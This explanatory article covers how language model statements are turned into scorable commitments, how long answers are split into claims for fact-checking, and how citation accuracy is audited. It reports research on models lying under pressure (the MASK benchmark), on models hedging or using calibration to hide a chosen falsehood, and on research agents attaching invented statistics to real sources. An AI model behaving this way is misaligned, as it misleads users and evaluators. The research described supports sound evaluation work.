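# Turning language model claims into commitments that can be scored against reality

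## What makes a model's statement checkable

Large language models make many statements about the world, on anything from drug doses to next year's inflation, and people act on them. Some of these statements are plainly right or wrong, but many are neither because they leave open what would count as being wrong. Researchers who want to hold models to account therefore try to turn loose statements into commitments that can be scored later. A commitment specifies what is being claimed, by when it should hold, how sure the model is, and what source will be used to judge it. It is still an open question whether such scoring makes models more truthful or only more cautious.

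### From a vague sentence to a commitment

In mid-December 2025, a model might have written that "the central bank will probably cut rates soon." This seemed sensible, because the US Federal Reserve had just cut its target range to 3.5% to 3.75% and its policymakers had projected one more cut for 2026, according to MNI's *Fed Cuts Rates, Higher Bar For More; Resumes Asset Buys*. But by 28 October 2026 the range was a quarter point higher, and the Fed left it at 3.75% to 4.00%, according to EconoTimes' *Markets Price a 70.7% Chance of a December Fed Rate Increase* (2026). By 4 December, markets expected an increase at the next meeting, according to EconoTimes' *Markets Price 94.6% Chance of a 25-Basis-Point Fed Hike Dec. 9* (2026). Someone could still defend the original sentence, because "soon" might extend to 2027, "the central bank" might have meant a different bank, and "probably" allowed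 for the possibility of no cut.

To make "the central bank will cut rates soon" checkable, each vague term needs a definition. "The central bank" can be defined as the Federal Reserve, and "rates" as the upper bound of its target range for the federal funds rate, at which US banks lend to one another overnight. "Cut" can mean any decrease, including an emergency one between scheduled meetings, and "soon" can be replaced with a start date and an end date. Struct's *Fed rate cut by December 2026 meeting?*, which lists a question that traders bet on, already contains much of this wording. Its rule names the Fed's official website as the primary source and sets the answer to "no" if the December meeting has not taken place by 7 January 2027 and the Fed has announced no cut.

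"Probably" is harder to repair, because readers disagree about what such words mean. *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, a text from the forecasting firm Good Judgment, describes a workshop in which professionals put a number on "a fair chance". The Joint Chiefs of Staff had used that phrase in 1961, when President Kennedy asked whether a CIA plan to topple the Cuban government would work. The participants' numbers ran from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%. The adviser who wrote the phrase reportedly said later that he had meant 25%. Sherman Kent, a revered figure in the CIA, proposed a chart that tied such phrases to numbers, but at the time the idea went nowhere, according to Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts*. No chart can recover what a model's "probably" stood for, so the model has to supply the number itself. Suppose it gives 75%. The sentence now reads:

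> There is a 75% probability that the Federal Reserve will lower the upper bound of its target range for the federal funds rate at least once between 16 December 2025 and the end of its December 2026 meeting. The source for checking this is the Federal Reserve's website. If no December meeting has taken place by 7 January 2027 and the Fed has announced no cut, the answer is no.

If a model gives a cut a 75% chance and no cut comes, the forecast was not necessarily a mistake, since it left a 25% chance of that outcome. The journalist David Leonhardt called a forecast "wrong" because it had given a law a 25% chance of being upheld and the law was upheld. Wharton uses the case to show that nobody can judge a single probabilistic forecast this way. Each commitment can be scored, but judging the forecaster requires scores from many of them.

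To score a model's statements, a person or a second model first splits the text into single claims and finds a source that could settle each one. The model then assigns each claim a probability. When the evidence is in, a judge settles the claim as true, false or void, and a formula turns the probability and the outcome into a score. Developers use the scores to train the model or to choose between models. Errors carry forward, so if the split garbles a claim, the judge settles something the model never stated.

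### Claims about now, claims about later, and the rest

A model can commit to a claim about what is already the case or about the future. Anyone with access to the Fed's website can check today whether "The Fed held its target range on 28 October 2026" is true, but "The Fed will raise its target range on 9 December 2026" can't be checked until the Fed decides. When the evidence arrives matters more than the tense of the sentence. A claim about last month's inflation concerns the past, but like a forecast, it can't be checked until statisticians publish the figure.

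Factual questions and forecasts test different abilities. A model may have met the answer to a factual question in its training text, or may find it with a search, so a correct answer shows knowledge or good retrieval. It cannot look up what will happen next month. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, sees forecasting as a way to test real skill, because experts and language models are both good at justifying themselves plausibly, and an outcome gives new evidence about their explanations. Evaluators have to wait for the outcome, but they can do some checks in the meantime. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, give the example of a claim about the weather on a particular day next year, which an evaluator can compare at once with the usual weather in that area. Such a comparison catches wild overconfidence but does not replace checking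 the claim against the outcome.

Some statements fit neither kind. "The cut was unfair to savers" is a value judgment, and no record settles it. "Without the cut the economy would have shrunk" is a counterfactual, a claim about a world nobody can observe. People make counterfactual claims more often than they notice, since calling a policy a mistake implies that some other policy would have turned out better. "Lower rates are good for growth" is a loose generality because it doesn't specify which rates, whose growth, or over how many years.

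*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to reject claims that a third party couldn't decide yes or no without guessing. Claims that rest on words like "better", "strong" or "effective" fail if they have no measurable criterion. Comparisons pass if they come with a criterion. The prompt also includes a warning that a sentence can sound fine and still fail, which is relevant here because language models write fluently.

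Contested factual questions are harder to check. The effect of minimum wage laws on employment is a factual question, but informed people confidently disagree about it without either side making an obvious error. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators penalise a flat assertion on such a question and accept one that acknowledges the disagreement. A model can also make a related claim that a source does settle, such as what surveys of economists report. However, those surveys show what economists think, which may differ from the laws' actual effect.

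### Weather forecasters, pundits and AI

An early landmark in scoring probabilities came from meteorology, where forecasters had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) of the US Weather Bureau pointed out that a forecaster who knows the grading scheme may find it easier to study the scheme than the weather, and may then predict something other than what he expects. Brier called this "hedging" or "playing the system".

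Brier's remedy was to have forecasters state probabilities and to grade them with a formula that rewards them for reporting their real estimates. He remarked that a forecaster who writes only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". Ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who knew only that frequency and wrote 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

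Brier's forecasters had a fixed question to answer, whether it would rain, but political commentators usually don't. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. As Harford recounts, he responded by collecting verifiable predictions from experts and waiting to see whether they came true. In the resulting 2005 book, the specialists did barely better than random guessing.

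That exercise worked only because Tetlock had asked for predictions he could verify. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) explained that high-status pundits, left to themselves, describe a vivid scenario but specify no conditions, time frame or likelihood, so there is nothing to assess. He conceded that this is quite rational for people who need to stay credible with their followers in a world full of surprises. Forecasting tournaments prevent this vagueness by making entrants put explicit probabilities on well-defined outcomes with deadlines. AI systems now answer the same type of question, and Harford reports that they do about as well as the market on interest rate decisions.

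Human law and custom punish lies based largely on the speaker's intention, but it is unclear what intention would mean for a program. In 2021, Evans and colleagues proposed that AI systems should instead avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this at the time.

In the proposal's example, a system sells hats and claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one band of it. The claim is negligent if almost all other AI systems in the same trade would answer more truthfully about those hats or admit that they don't know. The standard is based on what AI systems of the day can do, rather than what this one can do, so that a company can't excuse its falsehoods by deploying a weak model. The proposal also needs institutions to judge truth, and its authors worried that political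 interests might capture these institutions and use them for censorship or propaganda.

### Truthfulness, honesty, calibration and hedging

Suppose somebody asks a model on 1 November 2026 what the Fed's target range is. The right answer is 3.75% to 4.00%. The model's training text ends in December 2025 and the model cannot search the web, so everything it has learned points to 3.50% to 3.75%.

If the model gives that older figure as current, its answer is honest but false. Honesty means saying what one believes, while truthfulness means saying what is true and informative and avoiding what is false. If the user then presses for a higher figure until the model answers "3.75% to 4.00%", that answer is dishonest but happens to be true. The model could also answer that the range was 3.5% to 3.75% in December 2025 and that there is a 40% chance it still is. This is honest and useful, but judging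 whether 40% was a good estimate requires many answers, because calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. Or the model might reply that rates change often and that the user should consult official sources. This reply contains nothing false, but it is hedging because it leaves out the figure and date the model had. Hedging means avoiding penalties by being vague, staying silent, or stating less confidence than the evidence warrants.

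*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) collects definitions of honesty, some of which include truthfulness and calibration. Keeping the three separate is useful because honesty is by far the hardest to check. Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's internal workings what it assesses to be true. Where they cannot, honesty is "operationally undefined", according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

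*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's honesty separately from its accuracy. The researchers first gave models a reason to lie about a fact. They then asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms, took a consistent answer to be the model's belief, and compared it with what the model had stated under pressure. None of the leading models they compared in early 2025 openly stuck to its belief in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to be less honest, so accuracy is poor evidence of honesty. The benchmark does not count evasive answers as lies, so a model that dodged every question would earn a perfect honesty score, although the researchers report evasions separately.

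Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness as the target, partly because a judge needs only to compare the statement with the world. They also warned that training a system for honesty alone could lead it to believe falsehoods when they are advantageous. They acknowledged that a system could meet their narrow definition of truthfulness, avoiding falsehoods, by making no statements at all, so their fuller definition also requires it to be informative.

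Calibration doesn't guarantee truthfulness either. A model that assigns 90% to nine clearly true statements and one clearly false one is perfectly calibrated, and the false statement can be whichever one best serves the model's objective. Calibration is still worth knowing, but developers seldom publish it. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none reported calibration.

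A model can state real uncertainty without hedging. A forecaster who has no way to tell one day from the next should forecast the usual frequency of rain, and Brier designed his score to encourage this. Evans and colleagues would even let a model suggest that the Earth is flat, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees. They foresaw that models might then add caveats to every sentence, much as companies write terms of service that customers ignore, and hoped that annoyed users would push developers to cut back. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that a model that hedges on every response gives no useful signal.

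When a model attaches probabilities to many claims, we can measure whether it hedges too much. A single "60%" may reflect real doubt or only caution. But if nine in ten of the claims that the model puts at 60% turn out true, its probabilities are too low, either because understatement is safer or because it misjudges what it knows. The scores alone can't distinguish between those two explanations.

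## Splitting long answers into single claims and checking each

A one-paragraph biography can contain more than thirty statements, and a single verdict on the whole paragraph doesn't show which are wrong. Even a sentence is often too large a unit to check. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed statements that Wikipedia supported with ones it did not. Researchers therefore split long answers into single claims before checking them, a step they call "claim decomposition".

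### One sentence from start to finish

Suppose someone asks a model for a biography of Albert Einstein, and the answer includes this sentence:

> Arguably the greatest mind of his age, he published the theory of special relativity in 1905 and won the Nobel Prize in Physics that year.

The opening words are a value judgment, so the checking program sets them aside. Two statements remain, but "he" and "that year" mean nothing outside the text. The program replaces them with "Albert Einstein" and "1905". Researchers call this rewriting decontextualization. It matters because the later steps use only the claim, without the text around it, and a search for "he won the Nobel Prize in Physics that year" could return any male laureate. After the split, the program has two claims:

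1. Albert Einstein published the theory of special relativity in 1905.
2. Albert Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1905.

Some systems do these steps in a different order. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) first splits a similar sentence about Einstein, then flags the leftover "He" and uses a rule to replace it with his name.

The program then searches an encyclopedia or the web for each claim. A language model, the verifier, checks whether the retrieved passages support the claim. Here, the passages support the first claim but not the second, since Einstein received the prize for 1921. One claim out of two has support, so the sentence scores 50%.

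### FActScore and factual precision

FActScore turned this procedure into a measure that many later systems built on. It starts from factual precision:

> P = S / N

Here N is the number of claims in an answer, and S is the number the chosen source supports. A model's FActScore is the average of P over the prompts it answers, so refusals do not count. The formula assumes that the source settles each claim beyond debate, that all claims matter equally, and that the source never contradicts itself.

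Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because both fit these assumptions fairly well. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Annotators corrected a machine-made list of claims for each biography, and other annotators judged each claim. Precision was 42.5% for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, 58.3% for ChatGPT, and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Two people judged the same claims for a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of them.

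Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a language model whether each claim is true. For each of the three systems, at least one variant came within two percentage points of the human score, but no variant did so for all three. The variant that was off by 0.4 points for ChatGPT was off by 9.9 for PerplexityAI. The human scores were needed to know which variant to trust.

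Accurate averages can also hide mistakes on single claims. ChatGPT was the better verifier claim by claim, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, which raised its average scores. A smaller model made more mistakes, but they went in both directions and largely cancelled out. Accurate averages are enough for ranking models, but holding a model to a particular claim requires a correct verdict on that claim.

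### SAFE, VeriScore and Claimify

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) introduced SAFE, which was meant for more than biographies and checked claims with Google Search instead of Wikipedia. SAFE also added a step that rewrites vague references and another that drops irrelevant claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) later reused SAFE's verification prompt because its results had agreed strongly with human annotators' judgments.

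SAFE also came with a score that counts how many facts an answer supplies, since precision alone lets a model do well by writing less. The score, F1@K, combines precision with a second quantity, recall:

> R = min(S / K, 1)
>
> F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

K is the number of supported claims at which an answer earns full recall. Suppose K is 20. An answer with ten claims, nine of them supported, has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.45, so it scores 0.60. An answer with 30 claims, 21 of them supported, has a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.82 despite its nine unsupported claims.

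The evaluator has to choose K, and *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) sets it to the median number of claims that the tested models produced in each subject area. An answer's recall therefore depends on how many claims other models produce. Any supported fact also raises recall, whether or not it is important. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but leaves out how she returned to the line of succession.

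Song and colleagues built VeriScore because they thought SAFE extracted too much. SAFE used FActScore's splitting prompt, which treats everything in a text as a claim. It produced claims such as "3.2 is a number" and four overlapping claims about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum. VeriScore extracts only claims that can be checked against evidence, and it keeps a time or place attached to the claim it qualifies. Its splitter also reads up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can resolve pronouns while splitting. VeriScore extracted about two claims per sentence from biographies, but only about three per hundred sentences from fiction.

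Three raters preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments. The comparison somewhat favoured VeriScore, because Song and colleagues asked the raters to pick the list with the least uncheckable content and, to save time and money, ran SAFE without its relevance check. In a separate test of the verdicts, all three annotators agreed on 82% of 50 claims. Of four models then given the same task, GPT-4o came closest to the human verdicts. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5.

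Claimify, the system that Metropolitansky and Larson built at Microsoft, can also discard a sentence that is too ambiguous. One of their examples credits AI with advances in renewable energy and sustainable agriculture "at Company A and Company B". Both companies may have done both things, or each may have done one. Claimify uses a language model to judge whether a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning, given the context. If not, it discards the whole sentence, including any clear part. When it does resolve an ambiguity, it usually puts the inferred words in square brackets so that readers can see which part of the claim is less certain.

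Metropolitansky and Larson compared methods for splitting answers into claims, using 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Three people labelled the sentences that contained a factual claim. GPT-4o made the remaining judgments, and the researchers spot-checked them.

| | SAFE | VeriScore | Claimify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on which sentences contain a factual claim | 65.0% | 79.0% | 91.8% |
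| Extracted claims that follow from the text | 96.6% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Checkable pieces of information captured | 87.4% | 56.1% | 87.6% |
| Claims whose missing context did no harm | 78.2% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

VeriScore almost never extracts a claim that isn't in the answer, but it misses nearly half of the checkable content. SAFE captures about as much checkable content as Claimify, but it also extracts a lot that can't be checked. These figures measure how well each method splits answers into claims, so they don't show how often the final verdicts would be right.

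The last row is the least encouraging, because even with Claimify about one claim in five lost context that mattered. For example, the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" came from a sentence about a podcast episode on electric vehicles. A search might find that Smith opposes regulating AI, and a verifier would then reject a claim the original sentence never made. To detect such cases, Metropolitansky and Larson restore the missing context and check whether the evidence and the verdict still hold.

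### The same answer, cut differently

A different splitter might have split the second Einstein claim into "Albert Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics" and "Albert Einstein won his Nobel Prize in 1905". Two of the three claims would then have support, and the score would rise from 50% to 67% even though the model's answer hadn't changed.

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on biographies of 500 people by each of 12 models. Depending on the splitting method, a biography yielded between 20.0 and 42.3 claims that its own sentences supported, and the FActScores also varied by method. The worked examples in the splitter's prompt seemed to matter more than the wording of the instruction. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators divided 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims.

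Splitting an answer into smaller claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California implemented a plastic bag ban" still contains the claim "California exists". Partly for this reason, they did not evaluate how finely answers were split.

Coarse claims also cause problems, because one wrong detail makes the whole claim count as false. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a figure for France's population that holds only for a certain year and only without the overseas departments. The system stores the core statement and attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers. It searches using all the parts together but scores each one separately. In the Einstein example, it would give credit for the prize and deduct credit for the date.

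Liu and colleagues tested TriQua and two older methods, including VeriScore, with recent open-weight models such as Qwen3.5 and GLM-5. On 157 of the old ChatGPT biographies, the automatic scores had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the human scores, but still differed from them by an average of 8 to 10 percentage points per biography. Some of that gap may not be error, because the human scores depend on how FActScore splits text into claims, and a method that splits it differently can produce a different score without misjudging any claim.

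The choice of verifier also affects the score. *MedScore* (2025) reports that, for medical answers, results vary greatly with the verification method. A statement such as "this model is 85% factual" therefore means little unless the splitter, source and verifier are also named.

### When splitting makes the verdict worse

A splitter can alter claims while separating them. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, describes an answer that gives the wrong birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the splitter writes down the correct date instead, the verifier approves it and the model gets credit for a fact it got wrong. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding every claim that the original sentence does not support. With their own splitter, doing so removed about 1 claim in 36. This filter would catch the corrected birth date, but it can't restore a claim that the splitter left out.

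Splitting can also lose the connection between two statements. "The factory closed because the tax went up" becomes "the factory closed" and "the tax went up", which may both be true even if the closure had another cause. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) addresses cases like this, where evidence supports a fragment but not the full claim. It uses the fragments to search for evidence, then tests that evidence against the full claim.

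*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature guaranteeing that splitting preserves truth. It adds that a claim can be logically sound and still mislead, because readers infer more than the claim states. The survey reports better results for arithmetic. One system compares financial claims with filed company data and uses a logic solver for the calculation. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92.

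Even a perfect split gives the verifier more chances to go wrong. If it judges each claim correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all of ten claims right only 60% of the time. Against this, short claims are easier to judge than long ones. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, express the trade-off as a formula:

> gain from splitting = A(short) × (1 − E) − A(long) × (1 − e)

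A is the verifier's accuracy on claims of a given complexity. Lowercase e is the chance that one search returns misleading material, and capital E is the combined error from splitting and from many searches. Splitting helps only if A rises enough on short claims to make up for the larger E.

Hu and colleagues tested how splitting affects verifiers by giving them ChatGPT answers both whole and split. They graded the verdicts with F1, which combines the share of a verifier's "supported" verdicts that were right with the share of supported answers it found. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 71.6 on whole answers to 69.4 with VeriScore's splitter and 54.3 with FActScore's finer one. The score of MiniCheck, a smaller model that specialises in fact-checking, rose from 48.1 on whole answers to 67.5 with FActScore's splitter.

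Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak verifiers and harm strong ones. The pattern is less clear in their other measure, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to supported and unsupported answers. By that measure, MiniCheck gained nothing from FActScore's splitter, and GPT-4o-mini gained two points from VeriScore's. How an answer is split seems to matter at least as much as how strong the verifier is. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o find and fix splitting errors, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 54.3 to 70.6, almost back to its score on whole answers.

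The effect of splitting also depends on the length of the text. Hu and colleagues joined single-sentence claims into texts of one to nine sentences and cut each text into a set number of pieces. For nine-sentence texts, F1 rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six pieces, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. For single sentences, F1 was highest without splitting, at 0.94, and fell to 0.85 with nine pieces.

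Other studies also report mixed results. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting claims barely changed GPT-4's accuracy, at two to four times the cost, and advised against it until it clearly improves accuracy. *QuanTemp* (2024), which covers claims about numbers, reports a 31.6% improvement from splitting. Many of those claims compare quantities, so a verifier has to look up each quantity separately anyway. If the pattern in Hu and colleagues' F1 scores holds, today's much stronger verifiers have less accuracy to gain from splitting claims finely. Splitting would still show which part of an answer is wrong.

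Recent work tries to fit the splitter to the verifier. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that verifiers performed below their best on the pieces that existing splitting prompts produced, and trained a small program to decide how finely to split. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained the splitter with reinforcement learning. They rewarded it when the verifier reached the right verdict and when a second model judged the claims to be good. Averaged over six test settings, verdicts based on the splitter's claims scored 71.8 on a version of F1 that counts supported and unsupported texts equally, compared with 69.8 for VeriScore's prompt and 65.5 for FActScore's. It produced about 8 claims per text, while FActScore's prompt produced 23.

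### Evidence that fits the whole claim but not its parts

These studies mostly ran a new search for each sub-claim. In practice, a checker may have only one set of articles about the whole claim. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters on 399 rumours posted on Twitter during five breaking news events. Annotators split the rumours with the help of a language model, marked the passages that bore on each sub-claim, and labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified. Qwen3-14B, a language model, then judged the full rumours.

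The model reached an F1 of 0.564 on unsplit rumours. When it also received each sub-claim with its own passages and the human verdict, it reached 0.627. When the researchers instead repeated the full set of articles after every sub-claim, it reached 0.587, a difference that may be due to chance. With matched passages but no human verdicts, it scored 0.549, lower than without splitting.

The score of 0.627 is an upper limit, because the human verdicts on the sub-claims already contain much of the answer. In normal use a model has to supply those verdicts too. When Qwen3-14B did so, the final score was 0.596 with matched passages and only 0.434 with repeated articles. With repeated articles, the errors on sub-claims carried through to the rumour, and the checker would have done much better by judging the rumour whole.

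### Disputed and thinly documented claims

For many claims, the available evidence is inconclusive. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted fewer than 3%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%, usually because the claim was too vague or because no result confirmed the link between its parts. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported". Inconclusive claims outnumbered contradicted ones 15 to 1 in that sample, so a low score is weak evidence that a model states falsehoods.

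FActScore has the same difficulty with obscure people. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the people mentioned most in its likely training text to 16% for those mentioned least. Models surely know less about obscure people, but a short Wikipedia page also leaves more true statements unsupported. For example, PerplexityAI wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities. Min and colleagues counted this as an error because his page did not mention it, though it may well be true.

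Disputed claims violate the formula's assumptions, and Min and colleagues advise against using FActScore for debatable facts or for sources that often conflict. QuanTemp has a separate label, "conflicting", for claims that are partly wrong, but the best system scored only 47 out of 100 on that class. Splitting can also turn a report of one side's view into a flat assertion. For example, "Many economists think that minimum wages reduce employment" is a checkable claim about economists, but a splitter might shorten it to "minimum wages reduce employment". Magomere and colleagues therefore have their splitter list relations such as attribution, cause and negation before it splits the text, so that the resulting claims can preserve them.

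A third verdict, "unverified", separates claims that lack evidence from false ones. It can also limit the damage when a verifier is unsure. In the rumour study, Akhter and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B, which labelled 16% of sub-claims unverified, with a smaller network that labelled 35% unverified. The smaller network was clearly worse at judging sub-claims, but with matched passages its labels led to almost the same average score on the full rumours (0.584 against 0.596), though its results varied widely between runs. Because it used "unverified" so often, it recognised only 4% of the false sub-claims, while Qwen recognised 31%.

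## Citations that a reader can verify

FActScore, SAFE and similar systems look for evidence after a model has answered. A model can also cite sources in its answer. A citation specifies which source should settle the claim, which is one part of a commitment. This saves readers a search, but it also lets the model choose the evidence they will use to judge it.

### Existence, support and reliability

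A citation commits a model to the source existing, supporting the claim, and being reliable. Suppose a model repeats the mistake that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1905, and adds a citation. A citation to a made-up biography fails because the source does not exist. A citation to the Nobel Prize's official website fails because the site lists Einstein under 1921, so it does not support the claim. A citation to a blog whose author made the same mistake fails because the blog is unreliable, even though it exists and supports the claim.

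All of these failures occur in practice. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, describes a reference with a real title and the right venue but all the authors wrong. *BizSage* (2026) compares its own research system with rivals and reports that about 40% of one rival's valid citations led to papers from unrelated fields. WebGPT, an early OpenAI system, relied on an unreliable web page when it answered that people can make a wish come true "by the power of thought".

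A program can check that a source exists by looking up its title or opening its link. A person or a model has to read the source to check that it supports the claim. Reliability is the hardest to check because it requires judging the source itself, and people may disagree about that.

### Finding evidence before, during or after writing

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only browser to search with Bing, follow links and save passages. When it stopped browsing, the model received the question and the saved passages and wrote an answer from them. The researchers collected about 6,000 human demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, and used most of them for training. People preferred the best version's answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time. The references were partly meant to help the raters, who could judge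 whether a passage supported a claim far more easily than they could research the claim themselves.

DeepMind's GopherCite went further and quoted its sources word for word. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) gave the model pages from Google Search and had it write an answer followed by a quotation. The software restricted quotations to text that appeared in the page, so the model could not invent one. Raters found 80% of its answers to short factual questions both plausible and supported, and 67% of its answers to questions that needed an explanation. When the system declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, those figures rose to 90% and 80%.

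A model can cite sources as it writes, or a program can add them afterwards. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, compared these methods using a benchmark called ALCE. For the first, they gave ChatGPT numbered passages and told it to cite them by number as it wrote. For the second, ChatGPT answered from memory, and a program then matched each sentence with the most similar passage.

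On questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", the passages fully supported 51.1% of sentences when ChatGPT cited them while writing, but only 15.5% when it answered from memory and citations were added afterwards. Yet the answers from memory were more accurate, containing 18.6% of the claims that the researchers looked for, compared with 12.0% for the answers written from passages. Irrelevant passages had made the answers written from them less accurate, while the answers from memory were often correct but resembled none of the passages. These results come from a 2023 model and may not hold for later ones.

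Some products now automate part of citation checking. Anthropic's Citations API, for example, gives the exact position of each cited passage in its source, according to *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026).

Research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports, have a harder task because the material passes through several models. In Nvidia's open-source AI-Q, one model summarises web pages, another turns the summaries into notes with citations, and a third, the orchestrator, assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game of telephone, since each step can change a claim or lose its citation.

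### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao and colleagues measure support with two numbers:

> citation recall = sentences that their cited sources fully support / all sentences
>
> citation precision = citations that help to support their sentence / all citations

A sentence without a citation counts as unsupported. A citation counts towards precision only if its sentence has full support and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if it does not support the sentence alone and the other citations still support the sentence without it. Citation recall differs from the recall in SAFE's score, which measures how many facts an answer supplies.

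Here is a three-sentence answer with five citations, A to E:

| Sentence | What the cited sources contain | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein was born in Ulm and died in Princeton. | A gives the place of birth, B the place of death | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| He published the theory of special relativity in 1905. | C gives the year, D covers only his violin playing | Yes | 1 of 2 |
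| He won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1905. | E gives the year as 1921 | No | 0 of 1 |

Citation recall is 2/3, or 67%, and citation precision is 3/5, or 60%. A and B both count toward precision because the first sentence is fully supported only by the two together. Citing the mistaken blog instead of E in the last sentence would raise recall to 100% and precision to 80% without making the answer more accurate.

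A system could raise its recall by citing every page on the web for every sentence, but its precision would be very low. Copying is harder to rule out with citation scores. Gao and colleagues found that a system that returned the top search result and cited it got almost perfect citation scores, so they also score fluency and correctness. The copied passage scored poorly on fluency because it was unnaturally long, and a version cut to its first two sentences scored poorly on correctness because it left out too much.

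### Audits of search engines and research agents

Early in 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang reported the first large audit in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. They put 1,450 questions to each of four AI search engines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Human annotators found that, on average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. The share of fully supported sentences ranged from 68.7% for Perplexity to 11.1% for YouChat.

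By August 2025, the best system did much better, but others did not. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine search engines and research agents on 303 questions and used GPT-5 to judge which sources supported which statements. For GPT-5's own research agent, 79.1% of citations were accurate, and only 12.5% of relevant statements had no support in any listed source. The corresponding figures for GPT-5 with ordinary web search were 31.4% and 58.9%. YouChat's research agent listed 57 sources per answer, three times as many as GPT-5's research agent, but left two thirds of them uncited, and 74.6% of its relevant statements had no support. Small differences between systems mean little, because GPT-5's judgments correlated at only 0.62 with human labels and some of the systems it judged were its own.

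Onweller and colleagues tested whether each cited link worked, whether the page was relevant, and whether it supported the specific facts it was cited for. They used 130 research questions and 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. Among the leading companies' models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% supported the facts. For GPT-5.4, every link worked and 93.7% of pages were relevant, but only 47.7% supported the facts. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

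When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. They suggest that the models had too much material to combine accurately. Their scoring method may also explain part of the fall. They judged each citation separately, so when a sentence needed two sources, both citations could fail. Models that search more probably write more such sentences. Gao and colleagues' method would credit both citations.

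Hirsch and colleagues traced errors in three leading open-source research agents back to the step that caused them. Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The low scores had different causes. In MS-Agent, only about 11% of the errors in the final reports were hallucinations, defined here as statements that the material did not support. Most of the rest were missing or incomplete citations, and some citations pointed to the system's own notes instead of a source. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, and the system often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

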